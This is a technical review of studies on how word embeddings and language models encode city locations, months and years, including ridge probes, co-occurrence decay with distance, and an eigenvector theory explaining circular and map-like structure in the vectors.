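Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, used the positions of cities to compare different kinds of word vectors. They started with 640 cities and removed multi-word names, names missing from the models and names they knew to be ambiguous, which left 440. The 124 training cities were the most-mentioned ones on Wikipedia, chosen by hand to cover the globe evenly, and the other 316 were used for testing.

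Longitude is awkward for a regression because 179 degrees east and 179 degrees west are close together but numerically far apart. Konkol and colleagues avoided this by treating each city as a point on a sphere, with three coordinates. They predicted the coordinates with a ridge regression, then moved each prediction straight up or down to the sphere's surface before measuring its distance from the real city.

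| Vectors | Training text (billions of words) | Mean error (km) | Median error (km) | Share of ten nearest cities correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA | 1–5 | 1,437 | 1,159 | 42% |
| fastText | 1–5 | 1,686 | 1,429 | 34% |
| Positive PMI, compressed | 2.5 | 1,869 | 1,487 | 33% |
| Skip-gram, 5 words either side | 1–5 | 1,985 | 1,642 | 27% |
| GloVe, large corpus | 840 | 2,044 | 1,681 | 26% |
| Skip-gram, 2 words either side | 1–5 | 2,279 | 1,762 | 28% |
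| GloVe, small corpus | 6 | 2,604 | 2,116 | 22% |
| Skip-gram, grammatical contexts | 1–5 | 3,240 | 2,464 | 18% |
| Random placement | – | 10,007 | – | 3% |

LSA performed best, which surprised Konkol and colleagues. This is probably because it counts words over whole documents, which cover more of a city's surroundings than a few neighboring words do. The results for the three sets of skip-gram vectors fit this explanation. Levy and Goldberg trained all three on Wikipedia with 300 dimensions per word, varying only what counted as context. The mean error was smallest with the wide window, larger with the narrow one and largest when the context was grammatically related words, which mostly show that a city is something people live in or travel to.

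Training GloVe on 140 times as much text cut its mean error by only about a fifth. Lengthening its vectors from 50 to 300 entries cut the mean error from 3,776 km to 2,604 km. LSA's mean error kept falling slightly up to 600 entries.

Random placement misses by a quarter of the Earth's circumference on average, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) used a harder baseline in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, a study mainly about language models. They trained their probe on shuffled coordinates, so it could do little but predict a central location, and it missed by 6,870 km. With the correct coordinates, a linear probe on word2vec vectors missed by 3,447 km and a small neural network by 2,612 km. Their 3,527 cities included every city in their database with at least 100,000 people, so many were more obscure than those used by Konkol and colleagues.

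With most of the vectors, Konkol and colleagues located about 90 percent of cities to within 2,500 km of their true position, and the rest were much farther off. The main cause of these large errors was more famous namesakes. The vector for "Kobe" mostly reflects the basketball player Kobe Bryant, "Bismarck" the German chancellor and "Montgomery" a common personal name. The entity vectors that Gupta and colleagues used should avoid most of these errors. Errors had no clear relation to how often Wikipedia mentions a city, though the rarest names had already been removed from the list. Names that are also ordinary words, such as Phoenix, did not explain the errors either.

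### One hundred cities and seven properties

The first version of Barenholtz's paper, from March 2026, applied a ridge probe to 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors for 100 world cities, with 80 for training and 20 for testing. The targets were each city's coordinates and five other properties. The R² for founding year was about 0.26, and the results for the other properties follow.

| Property | R² with GloVe | R² with word2vec |
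|---|---|---|
| Longitude | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Latitude | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Average temperature | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Elevation | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| GDP per capita (logarithm) | −2.58 | −0.97 |
| Population (logarithm) | −2.96 | −1.77 |

The coordinate results agree with the earlier studies, and the temperature results add little to them because temperature depends strongly on latitude. The low scores are useful as negative controls, since they suggest that a probe cannot predict just any property of a city from its vector. Elevation is a good example, because the probe did little better than guessing the mean. Barenholtz also used correlations and word removal to look for the words behind these scores.

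The results for GDP and population are harder to interpret. An R² of −2.96 means that the probe's squared error was almost four times that of guessing the mean. Barenholtz warned that negative scores from so few cities don't show that the information is absent, and Gupta and colleagues had predicted GDP per capita with some success.

### Why GDP and population scored below zero

One difference is that Gupta and colleagues broke down their scores by attribute only for countries, while Barenholtz studied cities. Liétard and colleagues also studied cities, and predicted their populations from word2vec vectors trained on Google News, like Barenholtz's. A linear probe reduced the squared error by 63 percent compared with a probe trained on shuffled populations. With about 2,800 training cities and 300 weights, the shuffled probe should be only slightly worse than guessing the mean, so this corresponds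 to an R² of perhaps 0.6. City vectors can therefore encode population, at least well enough to distinguish Shanghai from a town of 100,000. If Barenholtz's cities were mostly large and famous, their populations varied less, which would have made them harder to predict.

Liétard and colleagues found the reverse for countries. Their linear probe did 24 percent worse than its shuffled counterpart. A neural network reduced the error by 62 percent relative to its own shuffled version, but mostly because that version did so badly. Relative to the linear probe's shuffled version, the reduction was 32 percent. Countries are therefore not generally easier to predict than cities. Population was hard to predict for countries in both studies.

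No comparable test exists for the GDP per capita of cities. The closest evidence is *Predicting Economic Development using Geolocated Wikipedia Articles* by Sheehan, Meng and colleagues (2019), which estimated the wealth of communities in five African countries from the ten nearest Wikipedia articles. Its neural network used document vectors and the distances to the articles, so it did not test city names. However, the study found that text contains information about economic differences within a country. A model that combined Wikipedia articles with satellite images of lights at night explained 64 to 76 percent of the variance in wealth.

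The vectors also differ. Gupta and colleagues used entity vectors with 1,000 entries, and Barenholtz used word vectors with 300. But ambiguous names would add noise to the predictions of every property, and the same word vectors predicted coordinates well. Worse vectors should also push the score for GDP toward 0, not far below it.

Could the 20 test cities be an unlucky draw? Barenholtz repeated the split ten times for latitude, longitude and temperature, but not for GDP and population, so those scores are certainly imprecise. Bad luck alone can't explain them, however. For a probe that always guesses the training mean, R² on the test cities is

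$$R^2 = -\frac{(\bar{y}_{\text{test}} - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2}{\text{variance of the test cities}}$$

With 80 training and 20 test cities, the training and test means typically differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which gives an R² of about −0.06. An R² of −3 would require a difference of 1.7 standard deviations, about seven times the typical difference.

The small training set is a more serious problem, because a probe that fits noise in 80 cities makes worse predictions for the test cities. In the simplest case, where the vectors vary equally in all directions and the regression has no penalty, the expected R² for a property that the vectors don't contain is about −80/219, or −0.37. Real vectors vary more in some directions than in others, which could lower R² further, but the ridge penalty is designed to limit this error. Gupta and colleagues had only about 100 training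 countries with a known GDP per capita, and they used no penalty.

A missing intercept would fit the pattern better. The intercept is the constant $b$ in the probe's formula, which lets the probe start from the average and use the vector only to predict departures from it. Without an intercept, the probe has to produce the average from the vectors too, while the penalty on large weights pulls its predictions toward zero. This hardly matters for latitude. If cities average 25 degrees north with a standard deviation of 25, predictions that are 10 percent too low reduce R² by about 0.01. But the natural logarithm of a big city's population is around 15, with a standard deviation of perhaps 1. Predictions that are 10 percent too low are then off by 1.5 standard deviations, and a probe that otherwise guesses the mean gets an R² of −2.25. The logarithm of GDP per capita also has a large average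 and a small spread.

This explanation is a conjecture. The first version describes a probe with an intercept, but the October 2026 revision states explicitly that all its results use one, which suggests that some earlier results did not. The revision also drops Barenholtz's own city set, which it says had 272 cities, and does not test GDP or population. It instead uses Gurnee and Tegmark's much larger collection of places, on which GloVe and word2vec reach an R² of only 0.47 to 0.57 for latitude and longitude.

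## Why co-occurrence that fades with distance yields readable coordinates

Regressions can recover coordinates from static word vectors, but that doesn't explain why a weighted sum of a vector's entries is enough. Karkada and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that how often two places or dates co-occur, corrected for how common each word is, depends only on the distance between them, and from this they derive how the word vectors must be arranged.

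### Co-occurrence as a function of distance alone

The assumption concerns the ratio inside the PMI formula. Write $x_i$ for the position of word $i$, which can be a month, a year or a pair of coordinates. Then

$$\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j} = \tilde{C}(\text{distance between } x_i \text{ and } x_j)$$

The function $\tilde{C}$ can have almost any shape, but it must be the same everywhere. January and February must co-occur more often than chance by the same factor as November and December, and two towns 100 miles apart in Ohio by the same factor as two towns 100 miles apart in Texas. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both words by the same amount leaves this factor unchanged. They expect it to hold if no place or date stands out for other reasons.

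Their calculations use the PMI-like score $M$, which can be computed from this ratio alone and so also depends only on distance. The function from distance to score is called the kernel.

Karkada and colleagues measured the kernel for months and years in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. For months, the score falls roughly exponentially with the interval, counting December and January as adjacent, and pairs with the same interval have similar scores. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the measurement on a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average score for each interval explained 87 percent of the variance in the scores of individual pairs. For years from 1700 to 2020, the score also follows an exponential, plus a constant. The years of the two world wars deviate somewhat because Wikipedia has many articles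 about the wars.

The evidence for places is thinner. Karkada and colleagues assumed a kernel for the US states instead of measuring one. They let the score fall exponentially with the distance between the states' centers and chose the two constants by eye. Geographers, however, have measured how the co-occurrence of place names changes with distance.

### Measured decay between place names

Tobler proposed his first law of geography in 1970, writing that "near things are more related than distant things". A year later, Tobler and Wineburg applied this idea to estimate the relative positions of 119 pre-Hittite towns in Cappadocia, in modern Turkey, based on which town names appeared together on cuneiform tablets almost 4,000 years old. Meijers and Peris (2018), in *Using toponym co-occurrences to measure relationships between places*, describe this as the first use of the method they know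 of.

Meijers and Peris searched about 25 million Dutch web pages for the names of 1,639 places. They kept pages with 2 to 25 different names, which excluded long lists such as address menus. They then fitted a gravity model, in which co-occurrences increase with the populations of the two places and decrease with the distance between them. Among the 100 largest places, 1 percent more distance meant 0.38 percent fewer co-occurrences, or 0.52 percent fewer when they included smaller places. Doubling the distance therefore reduces co-occurrences by 23 to 30 percent.

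Links between Wikipedia articles decline much more steeply with distance. Hecht and Moxley (2009), in *Terabytes of Tobler*, studied articles about places in 22 languages. An article was about 245 times as likely to link to one about a place within 50 km as to a random one. This excess disappeared by about 650 km. A link usually puts the name of one place in the article about the other, though links aren't the same as co-occurrences.

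Li, Sen and Hecht (2014), in *Leveraging Advances in Natural Language Processing to Better Understand Tobler's First Law*, used a broader measure of relatedness that combines Wikipedia's text, links and categories. Across 20 languages, pairs of places less than 50 km apart had an average relatedness in the 93rd percentile, and pairs about 1,000 km apart were in the 70th. But the steady decline stopped at a distance that varied by language, from 850 km in Czech and Catalan to 2,300 km in Japanese. In Western European languages, relatedness peaked again at around 5,000 km, which Li and colleagues attribute to the many pairs of one place in Western Europe and one on the US East Coast.

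Indirect co-occurrence also reflects distance. In *Onomastics 2.0* (2013), the cosine similarity of city names in a Wikipedia co-occurrence network correlated strongly with the distance between the cities. However, the correlation was calculated from average distances for groups of pairs with similar scores, and averaging removes most of the scatter.

Co-occurrence may fade with distance partly because people write about places near them. *Geospatial analysis of toponyms in geotagged social media posts* (2024) found that, outside a core area around a place, the probability of a Twitter post containing the place's name falls off with distance as a power law. Many of the same people would therefore write about neighboring places.

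With a power law, PMI drops by the same amount each time the distance doubles, so it falls quickly at first and slowly later. Karkada and colleagues assumed a different shape, an exponential, for the states. Their most general result holds for any kernel, but their exact formulas for months and years require an exponential.

None of these studies tests whether distance is the only influence on co-occurrence, and the Dutch results suggest it is not the main one. Population and distance together explain almost two-thirds of the variation in co-occurrence among the 100 largest places, but the population of each place in a pair matters about three times as much as distance. If the two populations and distance are independent, distance explains only about a tenth of the variation that population leaves unexplained. The true share may be larger, because population only imperfectly corrects for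 how often people mention a place and distances vary less in a small country. But it is probably far below the 87 percent for months.

Distance can still strongly affect word vectors because it acts in the same way on thousands of word pairs, while many other influences vary from pair to pair and partly cancel out.

### Three towns on a line

Word vectors contain such consistent patterns because training recovers the leading eigenvectors of the table of scores. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when the table multiplies it. Its eigenvalue is the factor by which the table scales it. The table is the sum of the patterns given by its eigenvectors, each weighted by its eigenvalue, so the few with the largest eigenvalues reproduce most of it.

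Training word2vec is approximately a search for the vectors whose dot products come closest to the scores in $M$. If the vectors have $d$ entries, the best solution uses the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring their signs. Entry $\mu$ of the vector for word $i$ is then

$$w_{i\mu} = \sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}\; v_\mu(i)$$

where $v_\mu$ is the eigenvector and $\lambda_\mu$ its eigenvalue. To study a group of words such as the months, Karkada and colleagues first center it, which means subtracting the group's average vector from each member. If the vectors are long enough, the shape of the group then depends almost entirely on the scores between its members.

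Suppose three towns, A, B and C, lie on a straight road, one unit apart. The kernel is 1 at distance 0, 0.5 at distance 1 and 0.25 at distance 2. Centering subtracts the mean of each row and column and adds back the overall mean:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{36}\begin{pmatrix} 16 & -5 & -11 \\ -5 & 10 & -5 \\ -11 & -5 & 16 \end{pmatrix}$$

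Multiplying the centered table by (−1, 0, 1) gives (−0.75, 0, 0.75), so (−1, 0, 1) is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.75. Its entries are the towns' positions along the road, measured from the middle. The other eigenvector, (1, −2, 1), has an eigenvalue of about 0.42 and separates the middle town from the two outer ones.

| Town | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.61 | 0.26 |
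| B | 0 | −0.53 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.26 |

These are the towns' vectors after scaling by the formula above. A linear probe that multiplies the first entry by 1.63 and ignores the second recovers the positions −1, 0 and 1. If we plot the vectors, the straight road becomes a V. It has to bend because the distance between the vectors for A and C is only 1.22 times the distance between those for A and B, and on a straight line it would be twice that distance.

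With only three towns, a probe that uses both entries can fit any labels, so the order of the eigenvalues matters. If the vectors had room for only one entry, they would keep position and lose the bend. Position comes first only because co-occurrence fades with distance. If the kernel were instead 0.25 for neighbors and 0.5 for the outer pair, the eigenvalue would be 0.5 for position and 0.83 for the bend. A one-entry vector would then keep the bend, and A and C would be indistinguishable.

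### Loops, open curves and maps

With more places, the eigenvectors become waves. Take evenly spaced points on a ring, such as the months. Multiplying by the table replaces the value at each point with a weighted sum of the values around it, and the weights are the same at every point. If the values form a wave, the result is the same wave, only larger or smaller. Every wave that fits around the ring is therefore an eigenvector, whatever the kernel, and the vector for a word at position $x_i$ is proportional to

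$$\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos k_1 x_i,\; \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin k_1 x_i,\; \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos k_2 x_i,\; \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin k_2 x_i,\; \dots\right)$$

Here $k_n$ sets how quickly the $n$th wave oscillates, and $\lambda_n$ is the strength of that wave in the kernel (its Fourier coefficient). A kernel that declines smoothly consists mostly of slow waves, so the slow waves come first.

The slowest wave for the months completes one cycle per year. Its cosine and sine place the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The next cosine and sine pair completes two cycles per year, and adding one of them as a third dimension bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringles chip.

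If the kernel is exponential, the size of each component has an exact formula. Let positions run from −1 to 1 and let $\sigma$ be the distance over which the kernel falls by a factor of about 2.7. The size of component $n$ is then

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, for example, the two-cycle waves are about half as large as the one-cycle waves.

Unlike months, years don't cycle back to the start after 2020. Karkada and colleagues show that the components are still sines and cosines, but the waves no longer complete a whole number of cycles, and the curve stays open. The first component increases with the year over most of the range. The second has one bend, so the two together form a horseshoe. Faster waves add ripples, which other researchers had already observed in language models.

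The first component only approximates the date. With $\sigma = 1$, it peaks about three-quarters of the way from the middle year to the latest and then declines. In the other direction, it reaches its minimum about three-quarters of the way to the earliest year and then rises. A probe can correct for this using the faster waves.

For places on a flat map, the waves run in two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues can derive them exactly for a regular grid that wraps around at the edges. Real places are unevenly spaced, so there is no general formula, but a computer can find the eigenvectors for any particular set of places. The leading eigenvectors should still vary slowly across the map, for instance from east to west.

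### Rebuilding a position from waves

A linear probe only adds up a vector's entries with different weights, yet the position on a ring is a straight line from −1 to 1 and the entries are waves. Adding enough waves can produce a line, as Fourier analysis shows:

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right)$$

The probe learns the weights $1, -\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{3}$ and so on, adjusted for the size of each component. The first sine accounts for 61 percent of the variance in position, the first two for 76 percent and the first five for 89 percent. The cosines contribute nothing, because they have the same value at $x$ and $-x$.

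Karkada and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Suppose the words lie on an evenly spaced grid in $D$ dimensions that wraps around at the edges, and slower waves have larger eigenvalues. If the vectors keep their $r$ strongest components, some linear probe has a squared error, relative to the variance of the positions, of at most

$$\varepsilon^2(r) \le \frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(\left(\frac{r}{V_D}\right)^{1/D} - \frac{\sqrt{D}}{2}\right)^{-1}$$

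in the limit of many words. $V_D$ is 2 for a line and $\pi$ for a plane. For large $r$ the bound shrinks as $r^{-1/D}$. Halving it takes about twice as many components for dates and about four times as many for places, because waves on a map can run in many directions. The table converts the bound into the lowest possible R² of the best probe.

| Components kept | Dates ($D = 1$) | Places ($D = 2$) |
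|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

These values measure how well a probe can fit the places or dates, not how well it predicts unseen ones. They also understate the fit for anything that doesn't wrap around. On a ring, the position jumps from 1 back to −1 at a single point, which smooth waves reproduce poorly. A timeline has no such jump, and with the exponential kernel and $\sigma = 1$, its first component alone accounts for about 95 percent of the variance in date. This may be why so few components are enough for a fairly good timeline.

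Karkada and colleagues tested the predicted rate on Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they trained a probe without a ridge penalty on 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on another 60. As the number of components increased, the training error fell about as fast as the theory predicts. The error on unseen years rose sharply as the number of components approached 60, the number of training years, but a ridge penalty removed this peak.

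### How well the predictions match

The best numerical evidence comes from months. When Storan and colleagues built vectors from their small Wikipedia sample, neighboring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle and 66 on the second, compared with predictions of 30 and 60 degrees. The average cosine between the predicted and actual positions on these two circles was 0.96, versus 0.35 for shuffled months.

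Karkada and colleagues compare most of their predictions with the data by eye. They plot two components of the vectors for historical years against each other and get looping curves that closely follow the predicted ones, apart from kinks at the world wars. When they treat phrases such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates of the year also follow the predicted curves. The theory predicts the overall size of the components less well. The vectors depend on the absolute values of the eigenvalues, and on Wikipedia about half the eigenvalues are negative, so the kernel measured from the scores differs slightly from the one that shapes the vectors.

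Karkada and colleagues also tested a language model, Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. They gave it short prompts such as "In the year 1776" and recorded the activation at the last token. The activations for months formed a loop and those for years an open curve, much as in the word vectors. But Gemma splits years into single digits, so its activations were also similar for years that end in the same digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, even though those years are far apart in time.

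The geographic comparison covers the 48 contiguous US states. With the assumed kernel, the score falls by a factor of 2.7 over 20 degrees of latitude, or about 2,200 km. Karkada and colleagues computed the leading eigenvectors and drew each as a colored map of the states. They did the same for Wikipedia word vectors, Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, a model that converts a whole text into one vector. In all three, the leading patterns vary slowly across the country and look similar to the predicted ones. They left out Gemma's strongest component, which mainly separates states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the others.

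This is good evidence that location is one of the main ways state names differ in these models, but much weaker evidence for translation symmetry. As Karkada and colleagues note, the predicted patterns hardly depend on the kernel's constants, so the match can't show that the assumed kernel is correct. Dividing the states into a few large regions, such as the South and New England, could also produce patterns that vary slowly across the map.

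The night sky provides a stricter test in two dimensions. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave models prompts about which of 188 stars, constellations and other objects appear close together in the sky, without mentioning coordinates. They then trained linear regressions to predict each object's position from the activations. Storan and colleagues extended the theory to spheres to explain the result. On a sphere, the counterparts of waves are spherical harmonics, and the three that vary most slowly are the three coordinates of a point on the sphere. Konkol and colleagues predicted these same coordinates for cities.

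In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the angle between two objects in the sky explained 49 percent of the variation in how similar their activations were. The three slowest harmonics were among the four strongest components of the activations. When Storan and colleagues aligned these harmonics with the sky, the average cosine between an object's position in the model and its true position was 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects. The next-slowest harmonics were the next strongest, as predicted, and five of the seven models had the same order.

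Storan and colleagues also looked for the pattern in text, using the four of 24 astronomy books in which the co-occurrence of objects was significantly related to their positions. Vectors from these books, 131,000 tokens in total, placed 39 objects with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Choosing the books by this relationship builds in part of the result. The general Wikipedia sample was 130 times larger but showed no such relationship, because the names mostly had other meanings there. In simulations, matching the model's accuracy took 32 to 64 times as much text like that in the four books. A large language model's training data could easily include that much, but the simulations assume that the kernel estimated from the books is exactly right.

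### Uneven spacing, borders and languages

Cities are spaced very unevenly, with many well-known ones close together in Western Europe and few in the Sahara. This distorts the regular waves of the theory, and the leading eigenvectors tend to fit the crowded regions best because those regions supply most of the pairs. The general idea still holds, but the error bound no longer strictly applies.

The kernel also differs from place to place. In *Mapping Cognitive Place Associations Within the United Kingdom Through Online Discussion*, Berragan, Singleton and colleagues (2024) collected eight million comments from British Reddit forums and linked places that the same user had mentioned. The links weakened with distance almost everywhere, but more steeply in rural areas, particularly in Wales and Scotland. This contradicts translation symmetry, which requires the same decline everywhere.

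The rate of decay also depends on the topic. Hu, Ye and Shaw (2017), in *Extracting and Analyzing Semantic Relatedness between Cities Using News Articles*, took more than 500,000 articles that mention the 100 largest US cities, sorted them by topic, and found different rates for different topics. Combining the topics still gives a single function of distance if every region has the same mix of them. But if articles about one region are mostly about sports and those about another mostly about politics, the two regions will have different kernels.

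Co-occurrence can depend on administrative divisions as well as distance. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that places co-occur more in news articles if they have the same administrative level or if one contains the other. In Meijers and Peris's Dutch data, Amsterdam co-occurs with The Hague, the seat of government, 10 percent more than population and distance predict. Newer suburban towns such as Almere co-occur with other places less than predicted.

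If a border raises the scores of all pairs within a country, some leading eigenvectors will be nearly constant inside each country and jump at the border. A probe can use these jumps to find a city's country, but not its position within the country. Louwerse and colleagues' map of Middle Eastern cities had this problem.

The decline with distance also varies by language. Hecht and Moxley found that doubling the distance between two places reduced the chance of a link by about 55 percent in the Slovak Wikipedia and almost 80 percent in the Dutch one. A model trained on many languages therefore learns from a mixture of kernels.

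Co-occurrence doesn't in principle have to keep falling over thousands of kilometers to yield a world map, because links between neighbors can join up into a map of the whole. Such a map can be sensitive to noise, however. If 100 towns lie on a ring, and each scores 1 with itself, 0.4 with each of its two neighbors and 0 with all others, the slowest wave still has the largest eigenvalue. But the next-slowest wave's eigenvalue is only 0.3 percent smaller, so a little noise would mix the two. With the exponential kernel and $\sigma = 1$, the largest eigenvalue is 3.7 times the next. Since relatedness stops declining steadily at 850 to 2,300 km, text should give a more reliable map of a region than of the world.

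If all 300 entries of a word vector encoded location as the theory describes, a probe could fit places with an R² of at least 0.93. With real vectors, Barenholtz got roughly 0.5 for Gurnee and Tegmark's places. Part of the gap arises because his scores are for places the probe was not fitted to, and because word vectors also encode other information about a place.

The theory so far considers only how often place names or dates co-occur with each other. But Karkada and colleagues found that the circle of months remains even when all the counts for pairs of months are removed, because other seasonal words also reflect the time of year.

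## Which words carry the signal: paired names, country names and regional vocabulary

Three kinds of words could add information about a city's location to its vector. The first is the names of nearby cities, which can appear together, like the pairs that Recchia and Louwerse counted. The second is the names of countries and regions. Lyon and Marseille both appear near "France", even in texts that mention only one of them. The third is general vocabulary, because writers mention monsoons more often when they write about some parts of the world and skiing more often when they write about others.

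In ordinary text, the names of neighboring cities usually appear together, and with the same country names and regional vocabulary. To separate the effects of these three signals, researchers have written artificial text, deleted sentences or co-occurrence counts from real text, and removed directions from trained word vectors.

### Twenty invented cities

In *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (2020), Avery, Goldstone and Jones asked whether the earlier maps depended on nearby cities appearing together more often. They made three maps of 20 cities, named A to T, with the cities placed at random, in two clusters or in a circle. For every ordered pair of cities, they generated a three-word statement, such as "A north_of B". A separate set used only "near_to" and "far_from", where "near" meant closer than the average pair. Each set contained 380 statements (20 × 19).

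They built two corpora of 10,000 statements from each set. In the uniform corpus, every statement appears equally often, so every pair of cities co-occurs equally often. In the distance-based corpus, statements about nearby cities appear more often. (The printed formula gives distant cities the higher probability, presumably by mistake.) They then trained four standard methods on each corpus, drew maps with MDS and compared them with the originals using affine bidimensional regression.

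The table gives the range of $r$ for each method over the three maps and two sets of statements. The last row is for the researchers' own model.

| Method | Uniform corpora | Distance-based corpora |
|---|---|---|
| LSA | 0.20 to 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| Word2vec (continuous bag-of-words) | 0.11 to 0.77 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| GloVe | 0.06 to 0.77 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Positive PMI | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
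| Instance-based model | 0.83 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 |

With 20 cities, random points typically score about 0.3 on this measure. The standard methods produced 24 results from uniform text, and 22 of them were not statistically significant. The two exceptions, both 0.77, came from the clustered map with compass words, and GloVe's version did not separate the two clusters well. With distance-based text, 23 of the 24 results were significant.

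The uniform statements contain plenty of information about the maps, but counts of word pairs lose nearly all of it. "A north_of B" always comes with its converse, "B south_of A". Together, they give each city one count with "north_of" and one with "south_of", so a method that ignores word order can't determine which city is farther north. The count with "near_to" is only slightly more useful. It is higher for central cities, which have more neighbors, but it doesn't show which cities those neighbors are.

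The instance-based model keeps this information by storing every statement whole. To compare cities A and B, it takes a third word, such as C, and retrieves the statements that contain both A and C and those that contain both B and C. If A and B are both far from C, each search returns "far_from", and the cosine between the two results is high. If A is near B but C is far from B, comparing A and C by way of B sets "near_to" against "far_from", and the cosine is low. The similarity of two cities $a$ and $b$ is the sum over all third words $i$:

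$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \sum_i \cos\big(\text{context}(a,i),\ \text{context}(b,i)\big)$$

This model recovered every map from uniform text, with an $r$ of at least 0.83. Like the standard methods, it relies only on which words occur together, but it learns from groups of three words instead of pairs.

The 2021 journal version of *Reconstructing Maps from Text* concludes that standard models can produce a map only if co-occurrences between city names mirror the distances between the cities. This is true of the invented corpora, but it doesn't follow for natural text. The near/far corpora have a vocabulary of only 22 words, of which 20 are city names and none are countries, climates or languages. Avery and colleagues considered whether other words around city names had produced the earlier maps, but they couldn't test this with their corpora.

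### Deleting the months from Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues made much the same change to statistics from real text, using months instead of cities. In their table of scores for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia, they set all 144 entries for pairs of months to zero, the score for words that co-occur as often as expected by chance. (The abstract describes this as removing sentences, but they changed only these entries.) They then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers each from the altered table.

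The months still formed a circle in the right order. The similarities between their vectors also closely matched the original scores, although the altered table no longer contained them. Karkada and colleagues left May out of this search for the circle, as in their other analyses of word vectors, because "may" is also a common verb.

This result depends on the limited length of the vectors. Vectors with 1,000 entries keep only the strongest patterns in the altered table, whereas 25,000 entries would be enough to encode all of it, including the deleted entries. If the seasons are one of those strongest patterns, they also determine how similar January is to February, regardless of the table's entry for that pair.

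Karkada and colleagues then tested which words produce the pattern. They built a small table from the 12 months and ten highly seasonal words, again with zeros for all pairs of months. The circle reappeared for some vector lengths. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months were in no clear order.

The error in the circle shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the number of seasonal words added, so four times as many words halved the error. Words chosen at random from the vocabulary gave larger errors. The seasonal words came from the 100 words whose vectors were most strongly tied to a particular time of year. The experiment therefore shows that a few strongly seasonal words are enough, but not how many such words a typical text contains.

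### How a shared hidden variable fills the gap

Karkada and colleagues explain the result with a model in which the time of year, $t$, influences many words at once. Each word $i$ has a favorite time $t_i$, and its probability rises and falls around it:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

The function $g$ is highest at 0, falls off on both sides and averages zero over the year. "Ski" has its favorite time in winter and "beach" in summer. The model also assumes that words occur independently of each other once the time of year is fixed. Averaging over a year of length $T$ then gives

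$$\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} = 1 + \frac{1}{T}\int_{-T/2}^{T/2} g(u)\, g(u + t_i - t_j)\, du$$

"Ski" and "December" co-occur more often than chance because both are common in winter, even if neither word directly affects the other. In this model, how strongly two words co-occur depends only on the interval between the times of year when each is most common. This translation symmetry, which Karkada and colleagues had to assume in the rest of their theory, follows here from the hidden variable, the time of year, and applies to every seasonal word, not just the months.

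The eigenvectors are again waves around the year, but they now run through all $N$ seasonal words. Each wave's eigenvalue is a sum over $N$ entries of the table, so the eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to $N$. Deleting the pairs of months changes 144 entries however large $N$ is. By a standard theorem, a change to a table shifts each eigenvalue by at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of the change. A related theorem says that the eigenvectors barely turn if the change is small compared with the gaps. With enough seasonal words, the deletion therefore has almost no effect on the vectors.

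A simple case shows how quickly this happens. Let $g$ be a weak cosine wave, so that the PMI of two words is proportional to the cosine of the angle between their favorite times on the circle of the year. Take the 12 months and $H$ other words, both spread evenly over the year, and set all entries for pairs of months to zero. In the strongest pair of eigenvectors, the months still form a perfect circle. Its radius, relative to the circle of the other words, is

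$$\frac{2}{1 + \sqrt{1 + 48/H}}$$

| Other seasonal words ($H$) | Relative radius of the circle of months |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

In this idealized case, three other words are enough to put the months in order. Real co-occurrence tables also contain noise and many unrelated patterns, so having many seasonal words helps mainly by making the seasonal pattern strong enough to remain in short vectors.

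Karkada and colleagues write that a similar argument applies to geography, with location as the hidden variable, but they tested only the months, which are an easy case because there are just twelve. The 48 in the formula is four times the number of names whose mutual counts are missing, so the radius depends on the number of other words per deleted name. For 1,000 cities, you would need about 1,000 regional words to reach the radius that 12 seasonal words give the months.

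### Why the invented cities lost their map

Uniform sampling makes every pair of cities co-occur equally often, and it removed the map of the cities. Karkada and colleagues did nearly the same thing to months, setting the co-occurrence of every pair to the chance level, but the months still formed a circle.

Neither corpus size nor vocabulary size explains the difference. In the uniform corpora, every statement appears equally often, so a billion statements would have the same proportions as 10,000. The near/far corpora have 22 words, and so does the table with 12 months and ten seasonal words.

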